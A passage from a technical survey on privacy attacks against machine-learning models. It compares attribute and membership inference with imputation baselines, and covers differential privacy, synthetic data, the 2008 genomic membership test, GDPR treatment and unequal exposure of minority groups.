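Averages could hide people whose ethnicity can be inferred only with the model. Jayaraman and Evans therefore looked for patients who had at most a 30% chance of being Hispanic according to imputation from 5,000 Texas records, but who scored above 0.9 in the white-box attack. They found about 76 such patients per run on average, of whom about 39 were Hispanic. In the census data there were about four such people, three of them Asian.

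Jayaraman and Evans regard these 39 patients as the ones most harmed by the model's release, since imputation would have put them in the majority. If the imputation estimates had been accurate, at most 23 of the 76 would have been Hispanic, so the model does reveal something extra. But Jayaraman and Evans overstate the attack when they describe it as confidently identifying the 39, because the attacker sees 76 names and cannot tell which 39 guesses are correct. The 39 are also only about 1.4% of the Hispanic candidates.

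A stronger imputation method might also have found some of them. With 5,000 records, the imputation model never gave anyone more than a 60% chance of being Hispanic, but with 50,000 records some estimates reached 100%.

### Why removing records and differential privacy did not help

Jayaraman and Evans tested the obvious defence of removing exposed patients from the training data. They removed the roughly 39 exposed Hispanic patients and retrained the model. About 23 of them remained exposed, although the new model was not trained on their records, and about 11 other Hispanic candidates became exposed. The white-box attack's precision on its top 100 candidates changed by no more than the usual variation.

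The 23 patients show that the model could reveal a patient's ethnicity without that patient's record, because it had learned the pattern from similar patients. The other 16 may have dropped out because their records were removed, or by chance, since retraining a model on unchanged data also changes which people an attack flags. Retraining without removing anyone would show how much of the change is due to chance.

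Jayaraman and Evans also trained the models with differential privacy, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The Texas model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%, while the census model's accuracy stayed at 86%. The white-box attack worked about as well as before. With 50 known records, it found 46 Hispanic patients in its top 100, against 24 for imputation. On the census data it did slightly better, for example finding 76 instead of 67 with 50 known records. The noise had apparently strengthened the link between some neurons and race, as the average correlation of the ten most useful neurons rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

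This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only single records. About 14,000 of the 50,000 Texas training records belong to Hispanic patients, so a pattern they share remains if any one record is removed. As the guarantee implies, members were hardly more exposed than non-members. On the private Texas model, the white-box attack found 49 Hispanic patients in its top 100 when the candidates were members and 48 when they were not. On the private census model, the corresponding counts of Asian people were 88 and 89. For the ordinary models, the evidence that membership makes little difference comes mainly from the removal experiment.

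### How good the attacker's own data are

The comparison with imputation depends on what data the attacker is assumed to have. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) distinguish "ideal" imputation, where the attacker's data closely match the training data, from "practical" imputation, where they differ. They argue that real attackers can only carry out practical imputation, so an attribute attack that beats it shows a leak, even if ideal imputation would do better.

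They tested this with two attacks by Mehnaz and colleagues, one that uses confidence values and one that uses only predicted classes. The table shows accuracy across everyone in the training data. Adult is an older and smaller set of US census records.

| | Census19, marital status | Texas-100X, sex | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using confidence values | 62.6% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Attack using predicted classes | 61.2% | 61.5% | 70.6% |
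| Ideal imputation | 65.4% | 59.3% | 74.5% |
| Practical imputation | 63.0% | 51.6% | 65.1% |

The attacks beat practical imputation on two of the three data sets. On Census19, practical imputation was slightly better than both attacks, although the data it used did not match the training data. On the Texas data, the attacks beat even ideal imputation, by about two points.

The results depend on how Kabir and colleagues made the data differ. For Census19 and Texas-100X, they chose training records so that the link between the missing trait and the model's output was much stronger in some groups than in others, then gave the practical attacker ordinary records. In another test, on Adult, 52% of the training records had the trait, but as few as 10% of the attacker's records did. Imputation did worse than the attacks when that share was 10% or 20%, however many records the attacker had. Since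 an attacker can look up how common a trait like being married is and adjust the estimates, this is a severe handicap.

As Kabir and colleagues point out, an attacker rarely has 5,000 records that match the training data. But one trying to guess a hospital patient's ethnicity may well have census tables for the area. A tester should therefore report imputation results for several kinds of attacker, including one who uses the best public statistics.

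### Attacks that make only their surest guesses

Most tests with a non-member baseline compare average accuracy, so they can miss an attack that is right about a few people and abstains on the rest. In their 2025 paper, Francis and Wagner combine precision with the share of people about whom the attacker makes a guess, which they call recall (they count wrong guesses as well as right ones). Their score is the precision, reduced when recall is very low. With their default settings, an attack keeps 87.5% of its precision at a recall of 1%, 58% at a recall of 0.1% and almost nothing at a recall of 0.01%. They then compare the best attack score with the best baseline score:

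anonymity loss = (attack − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The loss is 0 if the attack is no better than the baseline and 1 if it is perfect. An attack that raises the score from a baseline of 0.75 to 0.95 gives a loss of 0.8, while one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 gives only 0.22, although both gain 0.2. Francis and Wagner treat a loss below 0.5 as safe and a loss above 0.5 as needing a closer look.

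They tested the measure on nine data sets after swapping values between records to disguise them. The attack finds the record that best matches what the attacker knows about a person and copies the missing value from it. When they had swapped 80% of the values, none of the 8,883 attacks scored above 0.5 on either their measure or the older kind of comparison. With only 20% swapped, about a quarter of the attacks scored above 0.5 on their measure but below it on the older comparison, mostly because the attacker was allowed to keep only the surest guesses.

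Francis and Wagner call the older results wrong, but this judgment depends on their own weighting of precision and recall, and they acknowledge that other weightings are possible. Still, the tests show that a non-member baseline that uses average accuracy can miss the same kind of attack that accuracy misses in membership inference.

### Synthetic data

Researchers also use these baselines to test synthetic data, which hospitals and statistical agencies publish in place of real records. Stadler and colleagues (2020) and Giomi and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on people whose records were used to generate such data with attacks on people whose records were not. The attacker never sees a model, but trains a predictor on the published records and uses it to guess a real person's missing trait.

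Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) tested 14 attacks against 13 ways of generating or disguising data in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*. Their score gives more credit for correctly guessing rare values, so always guessing the most common value scores 50 out of 100 when the trait has two values. In one experiment, the attacker tried to guess whether people in a data set of 1,000 had a high income, knowing everything else about them. The table compares the results for people in the data set with the results for similar people outside it.

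| How the publisher made the data | Score on members | Score on non-members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing rare records, releasing the rest unchanged | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| Swapping similar values between records | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop, which generates one attribute after another | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST with differential privacy, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
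| MST with differential privacy, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

TabDDPM and Synthpop reveal about the same amount about non-members, but TabDDPM reveals much more about the people whose records it was trained on, apparently because it memorised some of those records. For most of the other generators, the difference between members and non-members was too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the attacker's success came from population patterns. A data set of 1,000 people is small, and memorisation tends to matter less in larger ones. Averaged over the generators, the difference for one attack on income fell from 5.5 points with 1,000 records to 4.1 with 10,000.

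Differential privacy reduced the attacker's success in these tests more than it did in those of Jayaraman and Evans, but largely by making the data less informative about everyone. On a version of the data with 10,000 records and several missing traits, always guessing the most common value scored 10.5. One attack on MST's data scored 16.0 at ε = 0.1, 22.1 at ε = 1 and 24.1 at ε = 10. At ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee gives almost no protection, the attack scored only 25.4 because MST can represent only so much detail.

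Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, used an imputation baseline to test three methods that create artificial people by blending the records of similar real people. They guessed each attribute of those real people in turn, once with a predictor trained on the synthetic data and once with one trained on other real people. If the first predictor guesses better, the synthetic data must contain something specific to the people they came from.

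Synthetic records made from AIDS drug trial data gave better guesses for every attribute when the publisher used SMOTE, for 88% of attributes with Avatar, a method several hospitals use, and for 28% with Simulant. On breast tumour data, the figures were 100%, 100% and 70%. These percentages count every attribute that became easier to guess, however small the improvement.

### Whether guesses from population patterns harm privacy

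Researchers largely agree that a model can reveal traits of people whose records it never used. They disagree about whether this violates anyone's privacy.

Francis and Wagner argue that publishing a data set cannot violate the privacy of someone who is not in it and is independent of everyone who is. They call any guess that works equally well on such people an "allowed inference", but accept that it can still hurt someone. For example, data showing that smokers have higher medical costs may raise a smoker's insurance premium, whether or not that smoker took part in the study. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), on the 2020 census, also treats an unwanted inference as a breach only if including the person's own information caused it. If every accurate inference were a breach, publishing almost any useful medical or social statistic would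 be one.

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, considers attribute guesses from the position of the person whose trait is guessed. An attacker who is confident of someone's private information does not care whether that person contributed to the study. Cormode cites an example by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which an attacker knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A survey that reports the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Gross's height, though Gross was not in it. This is a disclosure under the statistician Tore Dalenius's older definition, because the attacker could not have learned the height without the survey. Differential privacy permits it, because the survey's average would be nearly the same with or without any one person.

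The version of the Texas model trained with differential privacy reveals practically nothing by Francis and Wagner's standard, because the attack does as well on non-members as on members. By Cormode's standard, it reveals a good deal to an attacker with 50 known records, who finds 46 Hispanic patients in the top 100 with the model and 24 without it.

Jayaraman and Evans take a position between the two. If the population patterns are already public, an attacker can make the same guesses by imputation, and the model adds no risk. If they are not public, a model that reveals them can harm people, which Jayaraman and Evans consider a legitimate privacy concern. Their position depends on facts that a tester can measure, but it means that whether a model is harmful depends on what the attacker already knows.

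European law does not clearly settle whether some baseline level of inference is allowed. In a 2014 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of EU data protection regulators, named inference as one of three risks to check before calling data anonymous, and defined it as deducing an attribute "with significant probability" from other attributes. Francis and Wagner point out that the opinion also accepts some "probabilistic inference" as compatible with anonymity, and they read this as support for an allowed baseline. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) reads the definition more broadly, so that any attribute someone can infer about a person counts as evidence that the data relate to that person, even if the person's own record barely affected the result.

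The distinction also determines how people can protect themselves. Refusing to contribute a record helps if the attack depends on that record, but not if the model has learned the pattern from thousands of similar people. In the second case, Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the only remedies are to limit who can use the model or what it discloses.

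## When a membership finding reveals a protected trait

A membership attack can reveal a trait that has no entry in the records because everyone in the training data shares it, whereas an attribute attack guesses an entry that is missing from a person's record. Suppose a clinic for bipolar disorder trains a model on its patients to predict who will need a hospital stay within a year. The model doesn't use the diagnosis as an input, since every patient has it. But someone who finds out that a woman's record was in the training data learns that she has bipolar disorder. Her diagnosis is health data under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the disorder will often count as a disability under Britain's Equality Act.

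The attacker must have her record in the form that the model accepts, without already knowing the diagnosis. An insurer might have her age, employment history and past hospital stays. But if the model also requires her dose of lithium, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for bipolar disorder, an attacker who knows the dose can probably already guess the diagnosis.

### From precision to the probability of a trait

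An attacker is rarely certain that a flagged person is a member. The probability that the person has the trait is therefore an average of two rates, weighted by the attack's precision:

probability of the trait = precision × r_in + (1 − precision) × r_out

Here r_in is the share of members who have the trait, and r_out is the share of non-members who have it. The formula assumes that non-members whom the attack wrongly flags as members have the trait as often as other non-members.

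Suppose the insurer tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the clinic's training data, a base rate of 1%. Everyone in the training data has bipolar disorder, and so do 2% of the others, who are undiagnosed or see other doctors. Before the attack, the probability that someone on the insurer's list has the disorder is about 3%. With LiRA's rates from the CIFAR-10 example, the attack flags 84 members and 99 non-members, a precision of 46%. All 84 members and about two of the 99 non-members have the disorder, so the probability for a flagged person is 86 in 183, or 47%.

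Most of the people the attack flags are not members, but being flagged still raises the probability that a person has the disorder almost 16-fold. An insurer who refused everyone flagged would turn away 86 people with the disorder and 97 without it. Not being flagged is only weak evidence that a person doesn't have the disorder, since the attack misses 916 of the 1,000 patients and the probability for an unflagged person is still 2.9%.

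The probability before the attack follows the same formula, with the base rate in place of the precision. Subtracting it gives the change that the attack makes:

change = (precision − base rate) × (r_in − r_out)

The attack therefore reveals something about the trait only if it reveals something about membership and the trait's rate differs between members and non-members. In the table, the attack's error rates stay the same throughout, and 2% of non-members have the disorder.

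| Training data | Base rate | Members with the disorder | Precision | Probability before the attack | Probability once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic | 10% | 100% | 90% | 11.8% | 90% |
| Specialist clinic | 1% | 100% | 46% | 3.0% | 47% |
| Specialist clinic | 0.1% | 100% | 8% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Study with equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers | 1% | 50% | 46% | 2.5% | 24% |
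| General hospital | 1% | 3% | 46% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

For the general hospital, even an attack with perfect precision would raise the probability of this diagnosis only to 3%. It would show that someone had been a patient there but reveal almost nothing about whether they had the diagnosis.

Wrongly flagged people may have bipolar disorder more often than the assumed 2%, because their records may resemble those of members. If 30% of wrongly flagged people had the disorder, the probability that a flagged person has it would be 62%. Part of that gain would come from resemblance to the clinic's patients and would expose people who had never been there. An auditor who knows the diagnoses can check the assumption by comparing how common the disorder is among flagged and unflagged non-members.

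### The genomic case of 2008

The best-known example of membership revealing a trait comes from genetics. To find genes linked to a disease, researchers compare people who have it (cases) with people who do not (controls) at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies. Many studies published only the frequency of each variant in each group, partly because averages over a thousand people seemed to hide every individual.

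Homer and colleagues had a forensic problem in mind, whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture left by many people, but their test works on published frequencies too. It requires the DNA data of the person in question and the frequencies in a reference sample of similar ancestry. At each position, the tester calculates

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

Y is the share of the person's two copies that carry the variant (0, ½ or 1), Pop is the variant's frequency in the reference sample, and M is its frequency in the study group. D is positive when the person is closer to the study group. If both copies carry the variant and the frequencies are 0.300 in the reference sample and 0.301 in the study group, D is 0.001. That means nothing alone, since two random samples of a thousand people typically differ by about ten times as much. But the person's own DNA pulls the study group's frequencies slightly towards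 them at every position. To add up the evidence from *s* positions, the tester calculates

T = average of D × √s / (standard deviation of D)

The square root of 500,000 positions is about 707, so an average shift of only a hundredth of a standard deviation gives a T of about 7. For someone outside the study, T should rarely exceed 2.

In the laboratory, Homer and colleagues mixed the DNA of up to 231 people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test found everyone whose DNA was present, including people who contributed only about 0.1% of the DNA, and produced no false positives. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged the contributors' relatives. Simulations suggested that 50,000 positions were enough to find one person among a thousand. Homer and colleagues warned that sharing only summary statistics does not fully hide a study's participants.

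In response, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted access to such statistics, and researchers had to apply to a committee to see them. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, also restricted access, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*. The NIH generally released the statistics together with the underlying data, so someone who only wanted to look up a frequency also received the participants' individual records. *Workshop on Sharing Aggregate Genomic Data*, the summary of a 2016 meeting at the NIH's genome institute (NHGRI), describes this as undesirable for privacy.

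### How often the genomic test was wrong

Everyone Homer and colleagues tested was in either the mixture or the reference sample, so their experiments did not measure how often the test flags an outsider. Braun, Rowe and colleagues measured this in *Needles in the Haystack* (2009), using data from a breast cancer study of American women of European descent. They used 1,045 women with cancer and 1,042 without it as the two groups, and held out 200 other women from the same study as outsiders. They also tested people from a separate genetic project.

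| People tested | 481,382 positions, threshold meant to flag 5% | 50,000 positions, threshold meant to flag 5% | 50,000 positions, threshold meant to flag one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (correctly flagged) | 99.8% | 96.3% | 36.3% |
| Held-out women from the same study | 69% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 90 other Americans of European descent | 94.5% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 90 Yoruba people | 100% | 95.6% | 2.3% |

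The errors have two causes. Variants at neighbouring positions tend to occur together, so half a million positions provide much less independent evidence than the formula assumes. Any difference in ancestry between a person and the two groups also shifts the test statistic D at many positions, which the test counts as evidence of membership. The false-positive rate therefore depends on ethnicity. When the test used all the positions, a threshold that should have flagged 5% of outsiders flagged every Yoruba person tested.

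At the middle column's rates for the women from the same study, more than 66% of candidates would have to be participants for 90% of the flagged people to be participants. The strictest threshold looks better, with 36% of participants found and one false positive among 200 women. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be about 42%, but that estimate depends on the single false positive.

Braun and colleagues also describe an attacker who already knows that a woman took part in the study, perhaps because she mentioned it, and only needs to determine whether she was a case or a control. The test put 2,083 of the 2,087 participants in the right group and assigned the other four to neither. A relative's DNA is enough for this attack. Among participants, the base rate of cancer is about 50%, and the test raises the probability to nearly 100% for the women it places among the cases.

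### What the data holders changed afterwards

The participants in the 2016 workshop judged the risk small for several reasons. An attacker would need the target's DNA data, which already reveal a good deal about health. Journals had kept publishing summary genomic statistics, and nobody had reported a breach. The risk falls when a study has more participants, covers a broad population or publishes statistics for fewer positions in the genome. But one participant warned that it was becoming easier to obtain someone's DNA for sequencing. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* describes a test for a single stretch of DNA that people inherit as a block, so an attacker may not need a whole genome.

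Green (2018) announced in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the NIH would again publish summary statistics without restriction for most studies, but not for those with greater privacy concerns, such as studies of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. According to UC Irvine (2018), researchers must state in their data-sharing plans whether a study is "sensitive", and institutions had six months to do the same for older studies. The exceptions for isolated populations and stigmatising traits fit the calculation above. An isolated population has few non-members, so the base rate is high, and a stigmatising trait makes a correct guess more harmful.

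The NIH has since taken a similar precaution with AI. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes any generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data as a derivative of those data. Approved researchers may train such models, but because the models may memorise and leak their training data, researchers may share them only with other approved users and must not keep them after the project ends. In December 2025 the NIH asked for comments on a proposed revision of its genomic data sharing policy.

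### Whether disclosure needs certainty

Jebreel and colleagues hold that a trait is disclosed only if the inference is unequivocal. For that, they argue, the training data must meet two conditions:

- The data must be exhaustive, meaning that they include everyone in some population. Otherwise someone outside the data may share the target's known attributes, and the attacker cannot be sure whose record it is.
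- The trait must be unique, meaning that no two records match on everything the attacker knows but differ in the trait.

They also require that the attacker could plausibly have the assumed knowledge of the target, and that the attack meet their limits on precision (95%) and cost. The target model must not overfit and must be nearly as accurate as the best available.

The exhaustive-data condition leads to what has been called the membership paradox. If the data are not exhaustive, anyone can deny being in them. If they are exhaustive, as in a national census, everyone already knows who is in them, so a membership attack is pointless.

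Thirteen published attacks were tested against these standards. None of the data sets was exhaustive. Of the 37 combinations of attack and data set with enough information to judge, 27 used an overfitted model, and only 12 of 50 combinations used a model with close to the best accuracy. No attack met all the requirements for reliability, computation and a realistic target. Two came closest, both on a set of handwritten digits, but one needed 50 extra models and the other was not precise enough.

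The clinic example fails Jebreel and colleagues' test but still exposes people. Its training data are far from exhaustive, containing only 1,000 of the 2,980 people with bipolar disorder on the insurer's list, and the attack has half the precision the test requires. Yet a membership finding raises the probability of a diagnosis from 3% to 47%. Jebreel and colleagues write that an effective attack should significantly change what the attacker believes about a person, and this one does. Requiring certainty makes sense for evidence in court, but an insurer or employer can act on much less certainty.

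The paradox also depends on what the attacker knows about the population. It holds for a census, because everyone knows that residents are in it, but not for a national register of people with bipolar disorder, because the attacker doesn't know who is on it. Everyone with a diagnosis would be on such a register and no one else would, so the probability that a flagged person has a diagnosis equals the attack's precision.

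The uniqueness condition is met automatically when all members share the trait, so it matters only for traits that vary within the data. If three of the clinic's patients match everything the attacker knows and two of them are also dependent on alcohol, knowing for certain that the target is a patient gives only a two-thirds probability of alcohol dependence.

Their criticism of the target models is stronger, since regularised models expose far fewer members than the overfitted models used in most published tests. But some of the failures they count are cases where evidence was missing. For LiRA on the Texas hospital records, they list a true-positive rate of 33.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a precision of 97% when one candidate in ten is a member. They could not judge whether the target model was overfitted or accurate enough, because the figures were missing. The attack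 also exceeds their limit on computation, which matters less for a small hospital classifier.

They advise developers whose data do not meet the conditions to do without privacy protections that could reduce accuracy, because in medicine even a 1% loss can be serious. For the clinic, this would mean accepting the insurer's list. When the data do meet the conditions, they recommend targeted measures, such as training on a random sample or ensuring that people with similar records have different values of the trait. If the clinic trained on half of its patients and the attack's error rates stayed the same, the probability for a flagged person would fall from 47% to 31%. But a model trained on less data may overfit more, which would make the attack stronger. Varying the trait would mean adding people without bipolar disorder. With 1,000 of them in the training data, the list would have 266 names,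 including the same 86 people with the disorder, so the probability would be 32%.

### Plausible deniability

A person has plausible deniability if a flag is weak enough that they can credibly say they were not in the data. At 46% precision, a flagged patient can truthfully say that most flagged people were never at the clinic.

The model's owner can also deny a claim. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how an owner can produce evidence that a model could have come from training data without a particular record. Training proceeds in steps, each of which uses a small batch of records to adjust the weights, and the owner can keep a log of the batches and the resulting weights. The forgery goes as follows:

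1. The owner finds every step whose batch contained the disputed record.
2. For each such step, the owner tries many random batches without the record and picks the one whose adjustment is closest to the original.
3. The owner writes these batches into the log in place of the real ones.
4. An outside checker repeats each logged step and confirms that the weights match within a small tolerance.

They produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the records in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, and concluded that an attacker could not "go to court" with a membership finding. The method fails for outliers, because no combination of other records has the same effect on the weights. Outliers are often the people whom membership attacks identify most easily.

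The forged log weakens a legal claim, but it should not change an insurer's estimate. A model's owner can produce a valid log for most records whether or not they were in the training data, so the log is not evidence either way. Refusing to produce one for an unusual record would suggest that the record was a member. Kong and colleagues also say that their method does not affect audits that developers run before release, when they know who the members are.

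Deniability protects people best when an accuser has to prove something. It gives little protection to a job applicant who never learns why an employer rejected them, and none to the 97 people on the insurer's list who do not have the disorder but whom the insurer treats as if they did.

### How European law treats the finding

European law raises separate issues for the person who makes the inference and the organisation that releases the model. The insurer who compiles the list is handling health information. In 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR covers information from which others can deduce a protected trait, such as a partner's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that Article 9's prohibition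 on processing such information applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. On this reading, Article 9 would protect all 183 people on the list, and the insurer would need to rely on one of its exceptions, such as explicit consent.

If the model itself contains personal data, the GDPR governs what the clinic may do with the model. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time and available technology. An attack that requires data closely resembling the clinic's confidential records might not meet this test if no outsider has such data, but one that needs only a laptop and an insurance file probably would.

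The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board adopted the opinion on December 17, 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, according to Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data*. Regulators must judge each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, both the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must be "insignificant". William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that extraction includes membership inference.

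The Opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but the word suggests a stricter standard than that of Jebreel and colleagues, who treat a trait as safe unless the attacker is at least 95% sure of membership. A list is hard to call insignificant when almost half the people on it are the clinic's patients, even though it includes only 8% of those patients. A regulator would have to decide whether precision or coverage matters more.

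Whether a model is anonymous can determine whether it is lawful to use. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use. Otherwise, regulators can impose fines, temporary restrictions or the erasure of unlawfully processed data. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to want a membership test that finds nothing, so a regulator should ask for LiRA's results at several base rates rather than the accuracy of a simple loss attack.

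Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both treat membership inference as a possible breach of the training data's confidentiality, as Kong and colleagues and Jebreel and colleagues report. The ICO enforces Britain's version of the GDPR, while NIST publishes standards and guidance but does not enforce privacy law. Jebreel and colleagues think regulators may be overestimating the danger and suggest relaxing the rules unless attacks improve.

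The European Union is considering changes to the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposed definition of personal data, data would not necessarily be personal for one organization merely because another could use them to identify someone. This could have let a clinic argue that its model was not personal data in its own hands, even if an insurer could use it to identify patients. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

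The member states rejected that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position on October 21, 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the position keeps the current definition and adds safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data to train AI models. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, which it must do before negotiations on a final text can start. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights league LDH, a coalition that includes LDH was still urging lawmakers on November 19 not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification.

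## Measuring exposure separately for each protected group

An attack's overall success rate mostly reflects the largest groups, so it can hide much greater exposure in a small group. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) trained 200 small neural networks on Adult, the older set of US census records, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The attack's membership advantage was only 0.4 percentage points overall, but it differed between racial groups by more than chance could explain. They warn of "privacy-washing", in which an organisation cites a reassuring overall figure to argue that its model is not personal data. In *Understanding Disparate Effects of Membership Inference Attacks and their Countermeasures*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2022) note that most studies report only the overall figure.

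### One threshold, two groups

Suppose an auditor runs a membership attack on 100,000 people in a city and uses the same threshold for everyone. The counts are invented.

| | Ethnic majority | Ethnic minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Non-members | 72,000 | 19,000 | 91,000 |
| Members flagged | 320 (4%) | 120 (12%) | 440 (4.9%) |
| Non-members flagged | 36 (0.05%) | 95 (0.5%) | 131 (0.14%) |
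| Precision | 90% | 56% | 77% |

The overall precision of 77% does not match the precision for either group. The attack finds minority members three times as often as majority members, but it also wrongly flags minority non-members ten times as often. The minority makes up 20% of the pool but 73% of the false positives. The 2008 genomic test had the same problem in an extreme form. Its threshold was meant to flag 5% of non-members, but it flagged every Yoruba person tested.

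Suppose the auditor gives each group its own threshold, so that both have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attack finds 5% of majority members and 7% of minority members. Most of the threefold difference disappears because it came from a threshold that was looser for the minority. Precision is now 85% for the majority and 79% for the minority. The minority's precision is lower only because its base rate is 5%, compared with 10% for the majority, and it would be 89% if the base rates were both 10%.

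An auditor should report results for both the shared threshold, which shows what would happen if an attacker ignored ethnicity, and the separate thresholds, which show how much the model reveals about each group's members.

### The procedure

1. Choose the groups, starting with the traits that the law protects, and find out which group each candidate belongs to. Some organisations keep this information from their model developers, so the auditor may need separate access.
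2. Collect members and non-members from each group who are otherwise comparable, for example patients of the same hospital in the same years.
3. Score the candidates and set a threshold for each group that gives the chosen false-positive rate. The records used to set the threshold should not be the ones being tested.
4. Count the members and non-members flagged in each group, and calculate the actual rates.
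5. Calculate each group's precision at several base rates that are realistic for that group.
6. Publish the counts with the rates, and test whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would produce.

It helps to measure each group's exposure with more than one attack. Wang and colleagues found that members detected by only one attack can have different model outputs from members detected only by another, so a single attack could miss most of the exposed people in one group.

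Low false positive rates are hard to measure for small groups. In the example, a rate of 0.1% among 19,000 minority non-members means 19 false positives, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.16%. Real data sets often have far fewer records. Adult has 353 people whose race is listed as "Other". If half of them are non-members, a rate of 0.1% means an expected 0.2 false positives, and even if the test flagged none of them, we could not rule out a true rate of 1.7%.

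Kulynych and colleagues train many models on different random halves of the data and measure every group's exposure on each one. They use a repeated-measures analysis of variance to test whether any groups differ, then compare pairs of groups, correcting for the number of comparisons. This guards against mistaking an effect of the random split for a difference between groups. But every model draws on the same people, so the tests cannot show that another 353 people from the same group would give the same result.

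### Thresholds that invent a difference

Kulynych and colleagues also found that a common way of choosing thresholds makes small groups look exposed when they are not. In this method, the tester tries every possible threshold on the target model's own members and non-members and keeps the best one for each group.

Choosing the best loss threshold for a group on the same records used to measure the attack overstates the attack's advantage, and the error is largest for the smallest groups. Suppose a group has one member and one non-member, and the model has learned nothing from either. Half of the time the member happens to have the lower loss, and the best threshold separates the two perfectly. The rest of the time the tester can do no better than flag both or neither, which gives an advantage of zero. The measured advantage therefore averages 50 percentage points, although the true advantage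 is zero. The error shrinks as the number of records grows.

The best-threshold method reported that smaller groups were more exposed even when it was tested on models that ignore their training data and therefore reveal nothing about it. The error grew as the group shrank, and in one data set the attacker appeared to have an advantage of 4 points against a group of 50 people. Two other methods, the shadow-model classifier and a threshold set at each group's average training loss, correctly gave results close to zero. Any auditor can run the same check before trusting a difference between groups.

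### Why small groups may be more exposed

If a group has few records, each one has more influence on what the model learns about the group. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, derive this by asking how much the model's output on a record changes if the developer leaves that record out. For a smooth model trained on *n* records, the change is approximately

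(1/*n*) · *s*′ · *H*⁻¹ · ℓ′

Here *s*′ is how strongly the output responds to the weights, and ℓ′ is how strongly the record's loss does. *H* measures how firmly the whole training set holds the weights in place. If the model learns about each group more or less separately, only the group's own *n*_g records hold the relevant weights, and the formula becomes

(1/*n*_g) · *s*′ · *H*_g⁻¹ · ℓ′

Other things being equal, someone in a group of 50 therefore changes the output on their own record 20 times as much as someone in a group of 1,000. The size of the whole training set cancels out.

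The result depends on the groups being different. If diabetes predicts readmission in the same way for every ethnic group, the model also learns about the minority from the majority's records, and group size matters less. The derivation is also an approximation for small changes, and it may not hold for deep networks.

In Kulynych and colleagues' simulations, exposure was most unequal when one group was small, but a slight difference remained for neural networks even when the groups were the same size, because one group was harder to learn. They proved that the best possible attacker's advantage on a group equals the total variation distance between the model's outputs for members and non-members of that group. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the probability that a member's output is in the set and the probability that a non-member's is. A model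 can be equally accurate for two groups and still have a larger distance for one of them.

### Early evidence on skewed data

*Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2019) changed a group's size while keeping its content the same, by reducing the photographs of cars in CIFAR-10 from 10% of the training data to 1%. When all classes were the same size, cars were less exposed than the average photograph. Once cars made up 5% or less of the data, they were more exposed than average, and the gap widened as their share fell.

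Truex and colleagues also attacked a model that classified photographs of faces by race and sex. The attack was right for 62.8% of photographs of white people and 89.9% of photographs of racial minorities. It was right for 68.2% of men and 76.9% of women, who made up less than a quarter of the training data. The overall accuracy of 70.1% would not, on its own, have shown how much more accurate the attack was for racial minorities.

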